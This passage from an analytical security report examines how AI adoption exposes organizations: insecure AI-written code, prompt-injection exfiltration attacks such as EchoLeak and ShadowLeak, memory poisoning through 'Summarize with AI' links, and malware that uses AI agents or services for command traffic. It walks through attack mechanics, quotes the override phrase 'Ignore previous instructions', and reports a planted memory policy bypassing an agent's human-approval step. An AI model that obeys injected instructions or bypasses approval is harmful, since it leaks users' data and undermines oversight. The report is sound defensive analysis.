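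The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the rate of working, secure code by 3.4 points on average, compared with having no neighboring applications. But many companies use AI mainly to extend existing software, where the state of the old code may matter as much as the choice of model.

A model's ability to find flaws is a poor indication of how secure its own code is. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, they attributed them to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Blain and Noiseux likewise found that models recognized 70 of 89 flaws they had produced.

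### From a flaw to a breach

Deng and colleagues found working public websites for only 11% of the applications they collected, so most may never have been used. Some of the other 89% may run on private networks, but attackers can't exploit flaws in a project that exists only as files on GitHub.

An attacker must also be able to reach the flaw in the running program. A dangerous function does no harm if nothing from outside can trigger it, or if an earlier check removes the dangerous input. The researchers' tests and review confirmed only 56% of the 2,125 candidate flaws in the 200 live applications. Blain and Noiseux triggered six of the seven flaws they selected for a similar check. The AI-written code in the seventh case was vulnerable, but a newer version of Python blocked the attack.

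Researchers have shown that flaws in AI-built applications can be easy to find. A public vulnerability record from 2025 describes websites made with Lovable whose databases had access rules so inadequate that people could read other users' data without logging in. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Among their 200 applications, Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. They also found a flaw that would have given an attacker full control of an application's server.

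The largest exposure came to light in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), researchers found 35,578 applications made with Grok that anyone could open without signing in. The applications exposed internal data from X and 31 other organizations. Some may not have been flawed, since people publish some applications for everyone to use. But an attacker would hardly have needed to exploit anything to get into those that held passwords or company data. The finding does not show that any criminals did so.

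Finally, an attacker has to use the flaw and get something of value from it. There is little public evidence of this. Zhao and colleagues write that attackers have already exploited some flaws in AI-written software, and Wu and colleagues say much the same. Both papers cite one source for this, a 2025 blog post from Databricks, a data company, and neither paper names a victim or describes an attack.

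Veracode argues that AI-written code is an urgent problem, citing a 2026 Verizon study in which attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more often than through stolen passwords. But Veracode doesn't break that figure down by who or what wrote the vulnerable software. Many of the flaws could be in older, widely used products that people wrote.

Attacks on AI-written code may also be happening without anyone recording them as such. An investigator can often identify the flaw an attacker used, but then has to find out whether a person or an AI wrote the flawed code, perhaps years earlier. Deng and colleagues could do this because Claude Code and Lovable leave identifying marks in a project's history. If a developer pastes code from a chatbot and saves it under their own name, the history will list the developer as the author.

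## How attackers exploit legitimate AI assistants and services

An organization that keeps fake AI tools off its computers can still face a risk from an AI assistant it chose carefully and got from the official source. Asaolu's remark in London that attackers can manipulate useful AI may refer to this risk. The best-studied method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in something it reads, such as an email.

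### How prompt injection steals data

Before a language model answers a question, the application using it usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any emails or web pages the question is about into one long text. Developers can label the emails as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in them. But the model has to read an email to summarize it, and it can't reliably distinguish data from instructions.

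Suppose a sales manager at a furniture company has an assistant that can read her inbox and the company's shared files. A competitor wants to know the company's bid for a hotel contract, so he sends her an email asking about chairs. Below his question, he includes an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the hotel bid and add an image to its answer, with the bid amount in the image's web address.

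That afternoon, she asks the assistant to summarize her new mail. It reads the white text, finds a bid of $48,500 in the shared files and puts the image in its summary. To display the image, her browser requests it from the competitor's server, using an address that contains "48500". The server logs the request, which gives the competitor the bid. At most, she sees a broken image in an otherwise normal summary.

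The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, named three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. Without any one of them, the competitor would not have got the bid:

- If the assistant read only mail from colleagues, it would not have seen the instruction, unless a colleague forwarded the email.
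- If it could read her new mail but not the shared files, it could not have found the bid. It might still have leaked something from another email.
- If the chat window refused to load images from outside websites, the bid would have stayed on her screen.

Blocking images is enough only if the assistant has no other way to send data out. An assistant that can also send email or open web pages could leak the bid that way. Removing any of the conditions also makes the assistant less useful, because people want it to read a customer's email, look up the relevant file and send a reply.

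### EchoLeak and later attacks on AI assistants

In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a similar attack worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, through a flaw it called EchoLeak. According to a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker had no access to Copilot and only had to send the victim an email. Copilot could read the victim's mail and any files the victim could open. When the victim later asked Copilot for sensitive information, the answer included an image whose address contained that information, and the browser loaded the image.

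Copilot already checked incoming content for prompt injection, removed external links from answers, and used a browser setting to block material from unapproved websites, but the attack got past all three defenses.

Researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click a link or open an attachment. The attack still required the victim to use Copilot.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison wrote on 11 June that the fix was out. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure potential damage, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The case study's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because the flaw was in a real product, though it has no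 known victims.

Researchers have since found similar attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email got the AI to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The visit came from OpenAI's servers rather than the employee's computer, so an employer that monitored its own computers and browsers might have found no trace of the theft.

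Other attacks need one click from the user. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) described such an attack on Copilot, which the security company Varonis had discovered. On 15 June 2026, twelve days after the London talk, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another, which could take emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature. The malicious link's web address contained a prompt, which Copilot treated as the user's own. Varonis combined this with two conventional web flaws to complete the attack.

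The Next Web pointed out that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it. Microsoft gave the flaw a public vulnerability number on 4 June, the day after Bradshaw and Asaolu spoke, and rated it critical.

Microsoft can fix each of these flaws as researchers report them, but SearchLeak came a year after the EchoLeak fix, in the same product family. More flaws will probably follow as long as models can treat data as instructions and assistants can open valuable files. Still, all four attacks were demonstrations by researchers, which show that such attacks are possible but not that criminals have carried them out.

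### Prompt injection on public websites

Researchers have searched the web for prompt injection to find out whether anyone uses it outside the laboratory. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that the technique's prevalence and real-world impact were still unclear when they began their study, one of the first large ones.

Google and the security company Forcepoint published their own searches for prompt injections in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Some of the instructions it found were meant to promote a website or keep AI systems away from it. Others were meant to steal data or delete every file on an AI assistant user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.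 In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, it said most of the people responsible "seemed to be running experiments or pranks".

Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*. That is fast growth for three months, but these cases were attempts, and most were crude.

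The search methods may have made attackers look less skilled than they are. Google looked for known attacks, and Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". These methods find clumsy attempts much more easily than carefully worded ones. Searches of public web pages also miss attacks sent by private email, which both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used.

Unit 42 researchers found more serious attempts, in which malicious websites contained instructions for AI systems to make unauthorized transactions, reveal sensitive information or destroy data. They also found their first case of instructions aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. If such a system followed the instructions, it could approve a malicious ad, which would help attackers who spread fake software through advertising.

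Unit 42 concluded that attackers are now "actively" using the technique. The websites support that conclusion, but an instruction on a page shows only what its author wanted. The instruction can cause harm only if an AI system with the right access reads and follows it. For example, an AI agent that can only summarize a page can't make a payment, whatever the page contains.

### Links that change an assistant's memory

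An attacker can influence an assistant's advice just by changing what is stored in its memory. Unlike data theft, this doesn't require a way to send data out.

Many assistants now keep a memory between conversations, which might note that a user prefers short answers or is working on a certain project. The assistant consults these notes when answering later questions, so a false note can affect its answers for months.

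In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding such notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons use an ordinary feature of most major assistants, which lets a link open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Companies used these prompts to ask the assistant to summarize the page and then remember the company. One company asked it to remember an event-planning service as the "universal lead platform for event planning". Another asked it to treat a financial blog as the best source on cryptocurrency in future conversations.

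Someone who clicked the first button would get the summary they wanted. Weeks later, they might ask the same assistant to compare event-planning services and get a recommendation the company had written for itself. They would have little reason to connect that recommendation to the button, and might not remember clicking it.

Like JustAskJacky's scheduled task, this change stays in place after the user closes the window. It is far less powerful, because a note in an assistant's memory affects its answers but can't give an attacker control of the computer. It is also easier to remove, since most assistants let users view and delete saved memories.

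Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies while reviewing AI-related links in 60 days of email. All the companies were legitimate businesses, in fields such as health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some may not have thought of this as an attack, since CiteMET, the free software package that supplies the code for the buttons, is marketed as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often.

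Microsoft called this a growing trend and said its variety suggested it was already widespread. One 60-day count can't show growth, and 31 companies is not many for a firm that, according to its Digital Defense Report (2026), screens 5.2 billion emails a day. But each prompt may have appeared in many emails, and Microsoft's count would have missed buttons found only on websites.

The count also covers attempts, and Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks against Copilot no longer worked.

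A criminal could use the same method to recommend a fake bank or a malicious download. Notes in an agent's memory can also affect what it does. Many agents ask a person for approval before they take a risky action. In tests by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, a false policy in an agent's memory was enough to bypass that step. Microsoft said email was the main route its red team had observed for planting false memories. Outside these tests, the promotional buttons remain the best-documented use of the method.

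### Malware that uses a victim's AI agent

Malware already on a computer can start an AI agent and give it instructions directly, just as the computer's owner can, so the attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in an email.

The s1ngularity malware used its victims' AI command-line tools to look for secrets. Programmers type requests to these tools in a text window, and the tools can read files and run other programs. For example, a programmer might ask one to find every file that mentions a certain customer.

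An ordinary infostealer looks mainly in places its author knows about, such as the folder where a browser stores passwords. An AI agent can work from a general description of what to look for, so it may also find a password that someone saved in a file called "notes for Monday". The agent has the owner's permission to open the file, and security software may treat its folder searches as normal.

The losses averaged roughly 9 secrets and 89 files per victim. A secret may be valuable despite its small size, because a single key can open a company's cloud account. Microsoft's figures don't show how much of the stolen data the malware could have collected without the AI tools.

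The infection came first in this case, so uninstalling the AI tools would not have kept the malware out. But the danger grows with the agent's access. An agent that can open the whole disk and log in to the company's cloud services is much more useful to an attacker than one that can open only one project folder. Digital Today's *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread* reported Microsoft's concern that an agent could become an unintended "double agent" if attackers abused its permissions.

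### How AI services hide malware traffic

Malware also has to communicate with its operators. JustAskJacky contacts an address full of random letters, which a careful analyst may notice in a network log. Attackers can avoid this by sending messages through a service that the company already uses. They have done so for years with Gmail, Dropbox and Notion, and can now use AI services too.

In July 2025, while investigating a months-long intrusion into an organization's network, DART found a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI. Microsoft described the backdoor that November in *SesameOp* (2025). DART concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

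SesameOp used the OpenAI Assistants API, a service that let developers build their own AI assistants. The attackers had an OpenAI account, and the backdoor contained a key to it. They used the account as a mailbox:

1. The backdoor registered the computer's name in the account, then checked the account's list of assistants. These entries were really messages, each with a label.
2. The label "SLEEP" meant that the backdoor should wait, and "Payload" meant that a command was ready.
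3. The backdoor fetched the command, deleted the message and its entry from the account, and ran the command on the victim's computer.
4. It sent the output back to the account and added an entry labeled "Result", so that the attackers knew to collect it.

The SesameOp backdoor compressed and encrypted its messages. It also encrypted the key, so OpenAI would have stored text that it couldn't easily read. JustAskJacky, by contrast, sends the key to its scrambled messages in readable form.

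Microsoft and OpenAI investigated and found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used OpenAI's models. The attack involved no AI model, and the attackers could have used almost any online service that stores text. They had not exploited a flaw in OpenAI's service, so there was nothing to patch, and OpenAI disabled the key and the account.

Check Point, another security company, demonstrated a method that does use a model. Its *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) describes a test program that sent and received messages through the public chat pages of Grok and Microsoft Copilot without an account or API key.

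The researchers built a website about Siamese cats to act as the attacker's server. Their program collected basic details about the computer it ran on and added them to the site's web address. It then opened Grok or Copilot in a hidden window and asked for a summary of the page at that address. When the AI visited the page, the site received the details. The page had a table of cat breeds with a column listing each breed's "favorite Windows command". The AI included the command in its answer, and the program ran it, opening the Windows calculator.

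Some of the AI services' safeguards reacted when the address contained obviously sensitive data, but encoding the data to look like random characters got around them.

The hidden window used WebView2, the Microsoft component that displays the chatbot in programs like JustAskJacky. All Windows 11 computers have WebView2, so its presence doesn't indicate an infection. Using it to contact an AI service would look especially normal for a trojan that includes a working AI assistant, though no analyst has reported that JustAskJacky hides its commands this way.

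| | SesameOp | Check Point's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Real intrusion, which DART investigated | Researchers' test with no victims |
| Service | OpenAI Assistants API | Public chat pages of Grok and Copilot |
| Role of the AI model | None | Visited the attacker's page and repeated the command |
| Account | The attackers' own OpenAI account | None |
| Where the commands were | In the OpenAI account | On the attacker's website |

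Check Point stressed that its method leaves the AI company with no account to close. That is an advantage over SesameOp, but the attacker still needs a website. Microsoft or xAI, the company behind Grok, could block its AI from visiting that site once somebody reported it. They could also require users to sign in before the AI opens web pages. Check Point told both companies what it had found.

Both methods work only after the attacker has put malware on the computer. The attackers who used SesameOp had also tampered with several Microsoft programming tools and installed other hidden programs that ran commands inside the network, so blocking OpenAI would have cut off one channel without removing the attackers.

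AI adoption helps attackers here mainly by making malware traffic less conspicuous. Malware can contact OpenAI from a company where nobody uses AI, as long as the firewall allows it, but the connection would look odd. At a company where hundreds of employees use ChatGPT, it would be one among thousands. Investigators can still check which program made the connection. A browser contacting an AI service is normal, but an unfamiliar background program doing so every few minutes is worth investigating. Check Point's method would be harder to spot this way because its traffic came from a browser component visiting an ordinary chat page.

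### What Microsoft's Azure figures measure

The Digital Defense Report offers one of the few numerical breakdowns of attacks on AI systems. It uses data from AI systems running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to Microsoft's November summary, four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity:

| Technique | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% |
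| Jailbreaks | 16% |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% |

The summary doesn't define these categories, and their names are ambiguous. "Malicious link injection" could mean that attackers put harmful links into material an AI system reads, or that they got the system to show harmful links to its users. The first would threaten the AI system and its data, while the second would mostly threaten users who click the links.

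A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules. It is often made by the model's own user, so many jailbreaks involve no intruder and no stolen data. Prompt injection usually comes from an outsider, but in a separate explanation of its security alerts for AI, Microsoft treats a well-known jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. The breakdown has no category for prompt injection, so attacks like EchoLeak could fall under links, jailbreaks or tool abuse, depending on who classified them.

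"Identity and credential abuse" presumably includes attackers who log in with stolen passwords or keys. They can do this to use AI models at the victim's expense. In its online overview of the report, Microsoft (2026) lists stealing AI computing capacity among attackers' aims, along with running malicious commands and taking data.

Even with clear definitions, these shares would not show which technique causes the most breaches. Suppose Microsoft observed 1,000 attempts in the reported proportions. If one of the 520 malicious links led to a breach, and 10 of the 100 attempts to abuse credentials did, credential abuse would have caused ten times as many breaches with about a fifth as many attempts. These success rates are made up, but real ones can easily differ this much. Attackers can send thousands of links automatically, while someone with a working password may need only one try.

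The shares also depend on what Microsoft's tools can detect. Microsoft's AI alerts work with Prompt Shields, a filter for malicious prompts. If the Azure figures rely on such alerts, they include many attempts the filter stopped and leave out successful attacks it didn't recognize. An attacker using a valid key may look like a normal customer and not appear in the figures.

The data cover AI systems on one company's cloud, so they probably don't include an employee who pastes a contract into ChatGPT or a programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop. Microsoft published percentages without the number of attacks or systems, so the figures can't show how likely any one system is to be attacked. A 52% share could represent a few thousand malicious links or many millions.

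## How often AI adoption leads to a compromise

No public figure shows how many organizations have been broken into because of AI they adopted. The published statistics cover exposure (how many employees use AI in ways that could help an attacker), detections (how many organizations had a particular malicious program) and breaches (how attackers got into organizations that lost data). A company could have 300 employees with personal chatbot accounts, one laptop infected with JustAskJacky and no breach, so a high figure in one category doesn't imply a high figure in another.

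### Unapproved AI use

Employees often use AI tools that their organization has not reviewed, a practice known as "shadow AI". Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* reports that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that didn't belong to their employer. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes both figures to browser monitoring by the company Keep Aware. If that is right, the figures reflect what people did, which is more reliable than asking employees whether they break the rules.

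The 45% includes approved use, such as an employee using a company-licensed assistant every day, because Verizon counted regular AI users "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), nevertheless announced that employees' use of unapproved AI had "tripled to 45%".

The 67% figure is closer to what Bradshaw was worried about, but it doesn't count fake tools. Someone who pastes a contract into the real ChatGPT from a personal account may leak the contract, but doesn't give an attacker control of the computer. Verizon's other evidence is also about leaks. Unapproved AI use had become the third most common non-malicious action by insiders that data-loss software detected. Source code was the material people most often sent to outside AI tools.

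Browser extensions are more relevant, because a malicious one can spy on every page a user opens. According to Kiteworks, a security company that summarized Verizon's full report, more than 15% of users at the average company had unauthorized AI extensions. Most of those extensions may be harmless, since "unauthorized" means only that the employer had not approved them.

Singh (2026), in *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind*, reported Microsoft's finding that 29% of employees admitted using unapproved AI agents for work. Employees may underreport this, and Singh doesn't say how many Microsoft asked. Singh also reported that 47% of organizations had security controls specifically for generative AI.

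### How many organizations had the malware

JustAskJacky ranked second among all the threats Red Canary detected in 2025, and Red Canary found it at 7.4% of its customers that year. According to Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026), the data came from 1,700 organizations, so 7.4% would be about 126 of them.

That is a lot of organizations for one malware family, but each needed only one infected computer to be counted. If every customer had 1,000 computers and each affected customer had one infection, about one computer in 13,500 would be infected. Large employers are also more likely to be in the 7.4% because they have more people who might install the malware.

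Red Canary counts threats that got past its customers' preventive controls, so the figure excludes copies that antivirus software blocked. It includes every program in the JustAskJacky family, so an employee who installed the sudoku game or the manual finder counts the same as one who installed Jacky. Red Canary hasn't published a breakdown by program, so the share of its customers with an AI-themed version could be well below 7.4%.

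The figure also counts infections rather than breaches, and Red Canary saw nothing beyond reconnaissance after installation.

Trend Micro published counts for "EvilAI", the group to which it assigns JustAskJacky. It began collecting data on 29 August 2025 and reported the results after one week. Its regional table adds up to 114 cases, but its table of the ten most affected countries adds up to 322.

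| Region | Trend Micro's regional count | Total for the listed countries in that region |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 56 | 146 |
| Americas | 29 | 102 |
| Asia, Middle East and Africa | 29 | 74 |
| Total | 114 | 322 |

The country table lists 58 cases in France alone, two more than the regional table lists for all of Europe. A complete list of countries could only widen the gap. Trend Micro's industry table adds up to 328, close to the country total, so the regional table is probably the outlier. The tables may count different things, such as organizations in one and computers in another, but Trend Micro doesn't explain the difference.

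The week that Trend Micro cited as evidence of "aggressive and rapid spread" can't show how fast anything was spreading, because there is no earlier week to compare it with. Trend Micro also didn't say how many customers it was monitoring, so neither total gives a rate. Many of the programs it counted, such as the recipe and PDF tools, had nothing to do with AI as far as their users knew.

### How attackers got in

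Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the company's investigations during 2025. Microsoft's latest Digital Defense Report is more recent, and *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) gives its main figures. *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports figures from Cisco Talos, which also investigates intrusions.

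| Source | Cases | Exploited software flaws | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, October 2024 to November 2025 | 31% | 16% |
| Mandiant | Investigations, 2025 | 32% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Microsoft, from Coker | Incidents, July 2025 to June 2026 | 24% | 23% |
| Cisco Talos, from Help Net Security | Investigations, January to March 2026 | 18% | Over a third |

Stolen credentials were the way in for another 13% of Verizon's breaches and 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

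The rankings depend on the period and the definitions. In Cisco Talos's data, exploited flaws peaked at 62% of cases in 2025, during a wave of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint servers, then fell to 18%. Microsoft's phishing figure rose from 7% to 23% in a year, but its separate figure for social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. Together they rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller increase than for phishing alone.

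Mandiant's list of entry routes has no category for AI. It would probably count a fake AI tool found through an advertisement as a "web compromise", along with poisoned search results and hacked websites. That category made up 8% of its investigations. Mandiant called it relatively stable, but wrote elsewhere in the same report that web compromises were increasing worldwide.

Fake AI tools could also be behind some cases in other categories. If an infostealer takes a password and another criminal later logs in with it, the case may be recorded as stolen credentials. Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with "prior compromise", in which one group of attackers uses access that another group had gained. Flaws in AI-written code are just as hard to find in the figures. Mandiant counts an attack as an exploit only if the flaw is numbered in a public vulnerability catalog, and flaws in a company's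 own website usually aren't.

Mandiant's investigators had seen AI-themed lures and the theft of passwords for AI applications, but the company gave no counts. It didn't consider 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI", and said most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. That judgment covers both attackers' use of AI and attacks on the AI that organizations adopt.

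### IBM's figures on AI-related breaches

IBM's annual study, conducted by the research firm Ponemon Institute, comes closest to a direct count. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of organizations had a breach targeting AI models or applications, compared with 13% in IBM (2025).

Ponemon studied 602 organizations that had each suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the 20% is a share of breached organizations. If, hypothetically, 10% of organizations had a breach in a given year, 20% of those would be 2% of all organizations.

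The most common causes, at 27% each, were mistakes in setting up cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications or the interfaces that connect programs. Attackers were exploiting badly configured cloud services long before companies ran AI on them. The AI system still matters in these cases because it gave attackers a target and perhaps a connection to other data.

IBM's figure for unapproved AI is higher. Cybersecurity Dive reports that unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* gave the earlier figure as 20% of organizations. Because one outlet describes a share of incidents and the other a share of organizations, the size of the increase is uncertain.

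The meaning of "involving" is also unclear. If a company's employees commonly use unapproved AI, an investigator could find traces of it in many incidents it didn't cause. To show that unapproved AI contributed to breaches, IBM would need to compare breached organizations with similar ones that had no breach, but its sample includes only breached organizations.

The same problem affects IBM's finding about access controls, which limit who can use a system and what they can reach. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reported that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls on their AI. If 90% of companies without such an incident also had inadequate controls, the 92% figure would be weak evidence that inadequate controls caused the incidents.

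IBM's headline finding was that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mainly for deepfake impersonation and malware. A company that used no AI could suffer the same attacks.

### What the companies behind the figures can see and sell

Most of these figures come from companies that sell defenses, and each sees a different part of the problem. Red Canary sees early infections at organizations that pay for monitoring, while Mandiant mostly sees intrusions serious enough for a customer to hire investigators. Both can therefore be right even though Red Canary finds JustAskJacky at one customer in 14 and Mandiant has few cases that began with a fake AI tool.

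Verizon depends less on its own customers because it combines cases from nearly 100 contributors, including law enforcement agencies and insurers. But contributors record cases differently, and Verizon acknowledges that many incidents lack specific details.

Microsoft's commercial interest can affect which numbers it publishes, even if the numbers are accurate. It recommended Agent 365, its own product for managing AI agents, alongside the 29% figure for unapproved agents. Similarly, in its September post about AI lures, Microsoft wrote that its security software contained more than 81,000 compromised accounts a month, but didn't say what share of attacks used an AI theme.

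Statements that work against a company's sales pitch deserve somewhat more weight. Google sells AI security, so Mandiant had little to gain from playing down AI's role in breaches. The same applies to Microsoft, whose Digital Defense Report says of weaknesses in how organizations control access, "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." But that describes tests by Microsoft's own red team, and criminals may choose different methods. Both companies also sell conventional security, so they can profit whether or not AI is blamed for breaches.

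### Does AI add attacks or replace them?

Bradshaw argued that AI adoption gives attackers new ways in and makes employees less careful. The best evidence for the first claim comes from attacks that need the victim's AI. The s1ngularity malware, which Mandiant calls QUIETVAULT, used AI tools already on its victims' computers, and Mandiant investigated one of the infections. EchoLeak could not have worked against a company without an AI assistant. Attacks on AI systems running on Azure also need the victim's AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) likewise concluded that AI was introducing new ways to attack, and the rise in IBM's figure from 13% to more than 20% suggests that such attacks are becoming more common.

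There is much less evidence that AI makes people careless. Bruggeman, the security executive at CBTS, told Security Magazine that curiosity about AI was drawing in people who might normally pause before clicking. This fits what Bradshaw said in London, but both comments are impressions from experienced people, and neither source includes measurements.

The opposing view is that criminals have put an AI label on tricks that already worked. In *AI brands as bait* (2026), which is about AI lures, Microsoft wrote that invoices, payment notices and delivery alerts "remain effective and continue to be widely used", but in the same sentence it called AI lures a shift that was likely to last.

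The volume of ordinary phishing supports this view. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counted about 7.6 billion phishing emails from April to June, or roughly 84 million a day. The fake ChatGPT billing campaign sent up to 100,000 on its busiest day, about one in 800 of the daily average. Other AI-themed campaigns add to that share, but they would have to be numerous or very large to account for much of the 84 million.

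The fastest-growing threat in that Microsoft analysis was fraudulent calls over Teams, which reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The attackers mostly posed as technical support, a trick that doesn't depend on the victim using AI. In an earlier breakdown of DART's own cases, Microsoft also reported familiar causes: phishing or social engineering started 28% of breaches, unpatched web systems 18% and exposed remote services 12%.

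Mandiant describes a case that closely resembles JustAskJacky but did not involve AI. An employee clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a popular program for logging in to other computers. The attackers passed the resulting backdoor to a second group, which stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was helping the company recover, someone there installed another trojan, and the same attackers got back in. This time the security team stopped the intrusion within two hours.

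This case shows how much damage a trojan like JustAskJacky could do, and that attackers can do it without using AI as bait. The evidence so far favors the view that AI is mostly a new theme for fake tools. Bradshaw's side has the better argument about AI systems that can read company data or act on it, because an organization without such a system can't be attacked through one. Those attacks still have few publicly documented victims compared with phishing and unpatched software.

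### A comparison that could settle it

A count of AI-themed attacks doesn't show whether they add to the total number of attacks. For example, a company's employees might install 20 malicious programs in one year, none with an AI theme, and eight fake AI tools the next year, after the company adopts AI. The count of eight doesn't show whether employees installed those tools in addition to the usual 20 programs or in place of some of them.

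| Malicious programs installed | Before | After, if AI lures replace others | After, if AI lures add to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-themed | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 28 |

A security company that reported only AI lures would announce a rise from zero to eight in both cases. Readers would need the total to see that the targeted company is no worse off than before in the first case.

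The total could have risen without AI adoption, so researchers would also need totals from similar companies that had not yet adopted AI. If those companies went from 20 malicious programs to 24 over the same period, AI adoption would explain about four of the eight extra installations at the first company. The comparison would be stronger if a large employer gave AI tools to randomly chosen departments first and counted infections in every department.

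The result could depend on whether "adoption" means companies providing AI tools or employees being enthusiastic about AI. Enthusiasm could make employees more likely to download Jacky, but a good approved assistant may give them less reason to. Employees at a company that bans AI may go looking for AI tools themselves.

The claim about carelessness is easier to test. Companies already send employees fake phishing messages to see who falls for them. Verizon compared methods used in such exercises and found that the median success rate was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. A company could offer a random half of its staff an unknown AI assistant and the other half an unknown PDF tool, using the same wording and web page design, and count how many in each group try to install it.

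Red Canary could also use the data it already has to publish monthly infections under each of JustAskJacky's names, along with the total for all trojans of this type. If the AI names became more common while the total stayed level, that would suggest AI was replacing other bait.

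## Which defenses stop which attacks

At Infosecurity Europe, Bradshaw said DART often recommends assessing the nonstandard applications on an organization's computers and removing any without a business need. Asaolu wanted organizations to give staff a clear roadmap for adopting AI safely, involve the board, and equip security teams to monitor for unusual behavior. This advice is sensible but general, so organizations have to turn it into specific controls.

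| Advice | Concrete control | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Review nonstandard applications | A regular inventory of installed programs, with a named person who decides what stays | Inventory software that also searches user profiles, and someone to ask employees what each program is for |
| Give staff a route to approved AI | A list of approved assistants, and a request form with a deadline for an answer | Licenses, and staff to review requests |
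| Involve the board | A director responsible for AI security, who gets regular reports on unapproved tools and overdue requests | Meeting time and a budget |
| Monitor for unusual behavior | Alerts about new scheduled tasks and unfamiliar programs that contact the internet | Monitoring software on every computer, and people to investigate alerts |

A software review limits how long a trojan stays installed but doesn't keep it out. At a company that reviews its software every 90 days, a JustAskJacky backdoor that runs every four hours could check in about 540 times between reviews. The board can pay for the other controls and decide whether the sales department gets a tool that the security team has refused, but it has no direct effect on malware.

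Most of this advice, and most government guidance on the same subjects, comes without measured results. The main exception is testing of AI-written code.

### JustAskJacky against five controls

| Control | When it would act | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-software list | Before the installer runs | A wait for each new program |
| Installation limits | At download or installation | A wait, and help from IT for routine installations |
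| Certificate revocation | At installations after the revocation | Almost none |
| Detection of the scheduled task | During installation | Occasional interruptions from false alarms |
| Network monitoring | At the first check-in or later | Less privacy |

With an approved-software list, or application control, Windows runs only programs that the organization has allowed, so blocking Jacky doesn't depend on anyone recognizing it as malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011), which the government agency updated in 2023, ranks application control among the most effective security measures but gives no figures.

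The rules can identify a program by its hash, by its publisher and product name together, or by its folder. The agency's sample rules for Windows allow programs in the Program Files and Windows folders, with some exceptions. Employees without administrator rights normally can't add programs to those folders. Jacky's installer is usually in the Downloads folder, so Windows would block it. If the installer ran anyway, Windows would block the copy of Node.js in the user's profile. The Australian Signals Directorate's maturity model, a graded set of security requirements, extends application control to user profiles and temporary folders.

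The agency also warns that measures such as a company portal for approved programs or a web filter that blocks downloads don't count as application control. A portal doesn't stop employees from running Jacky if they get it elsewhere.

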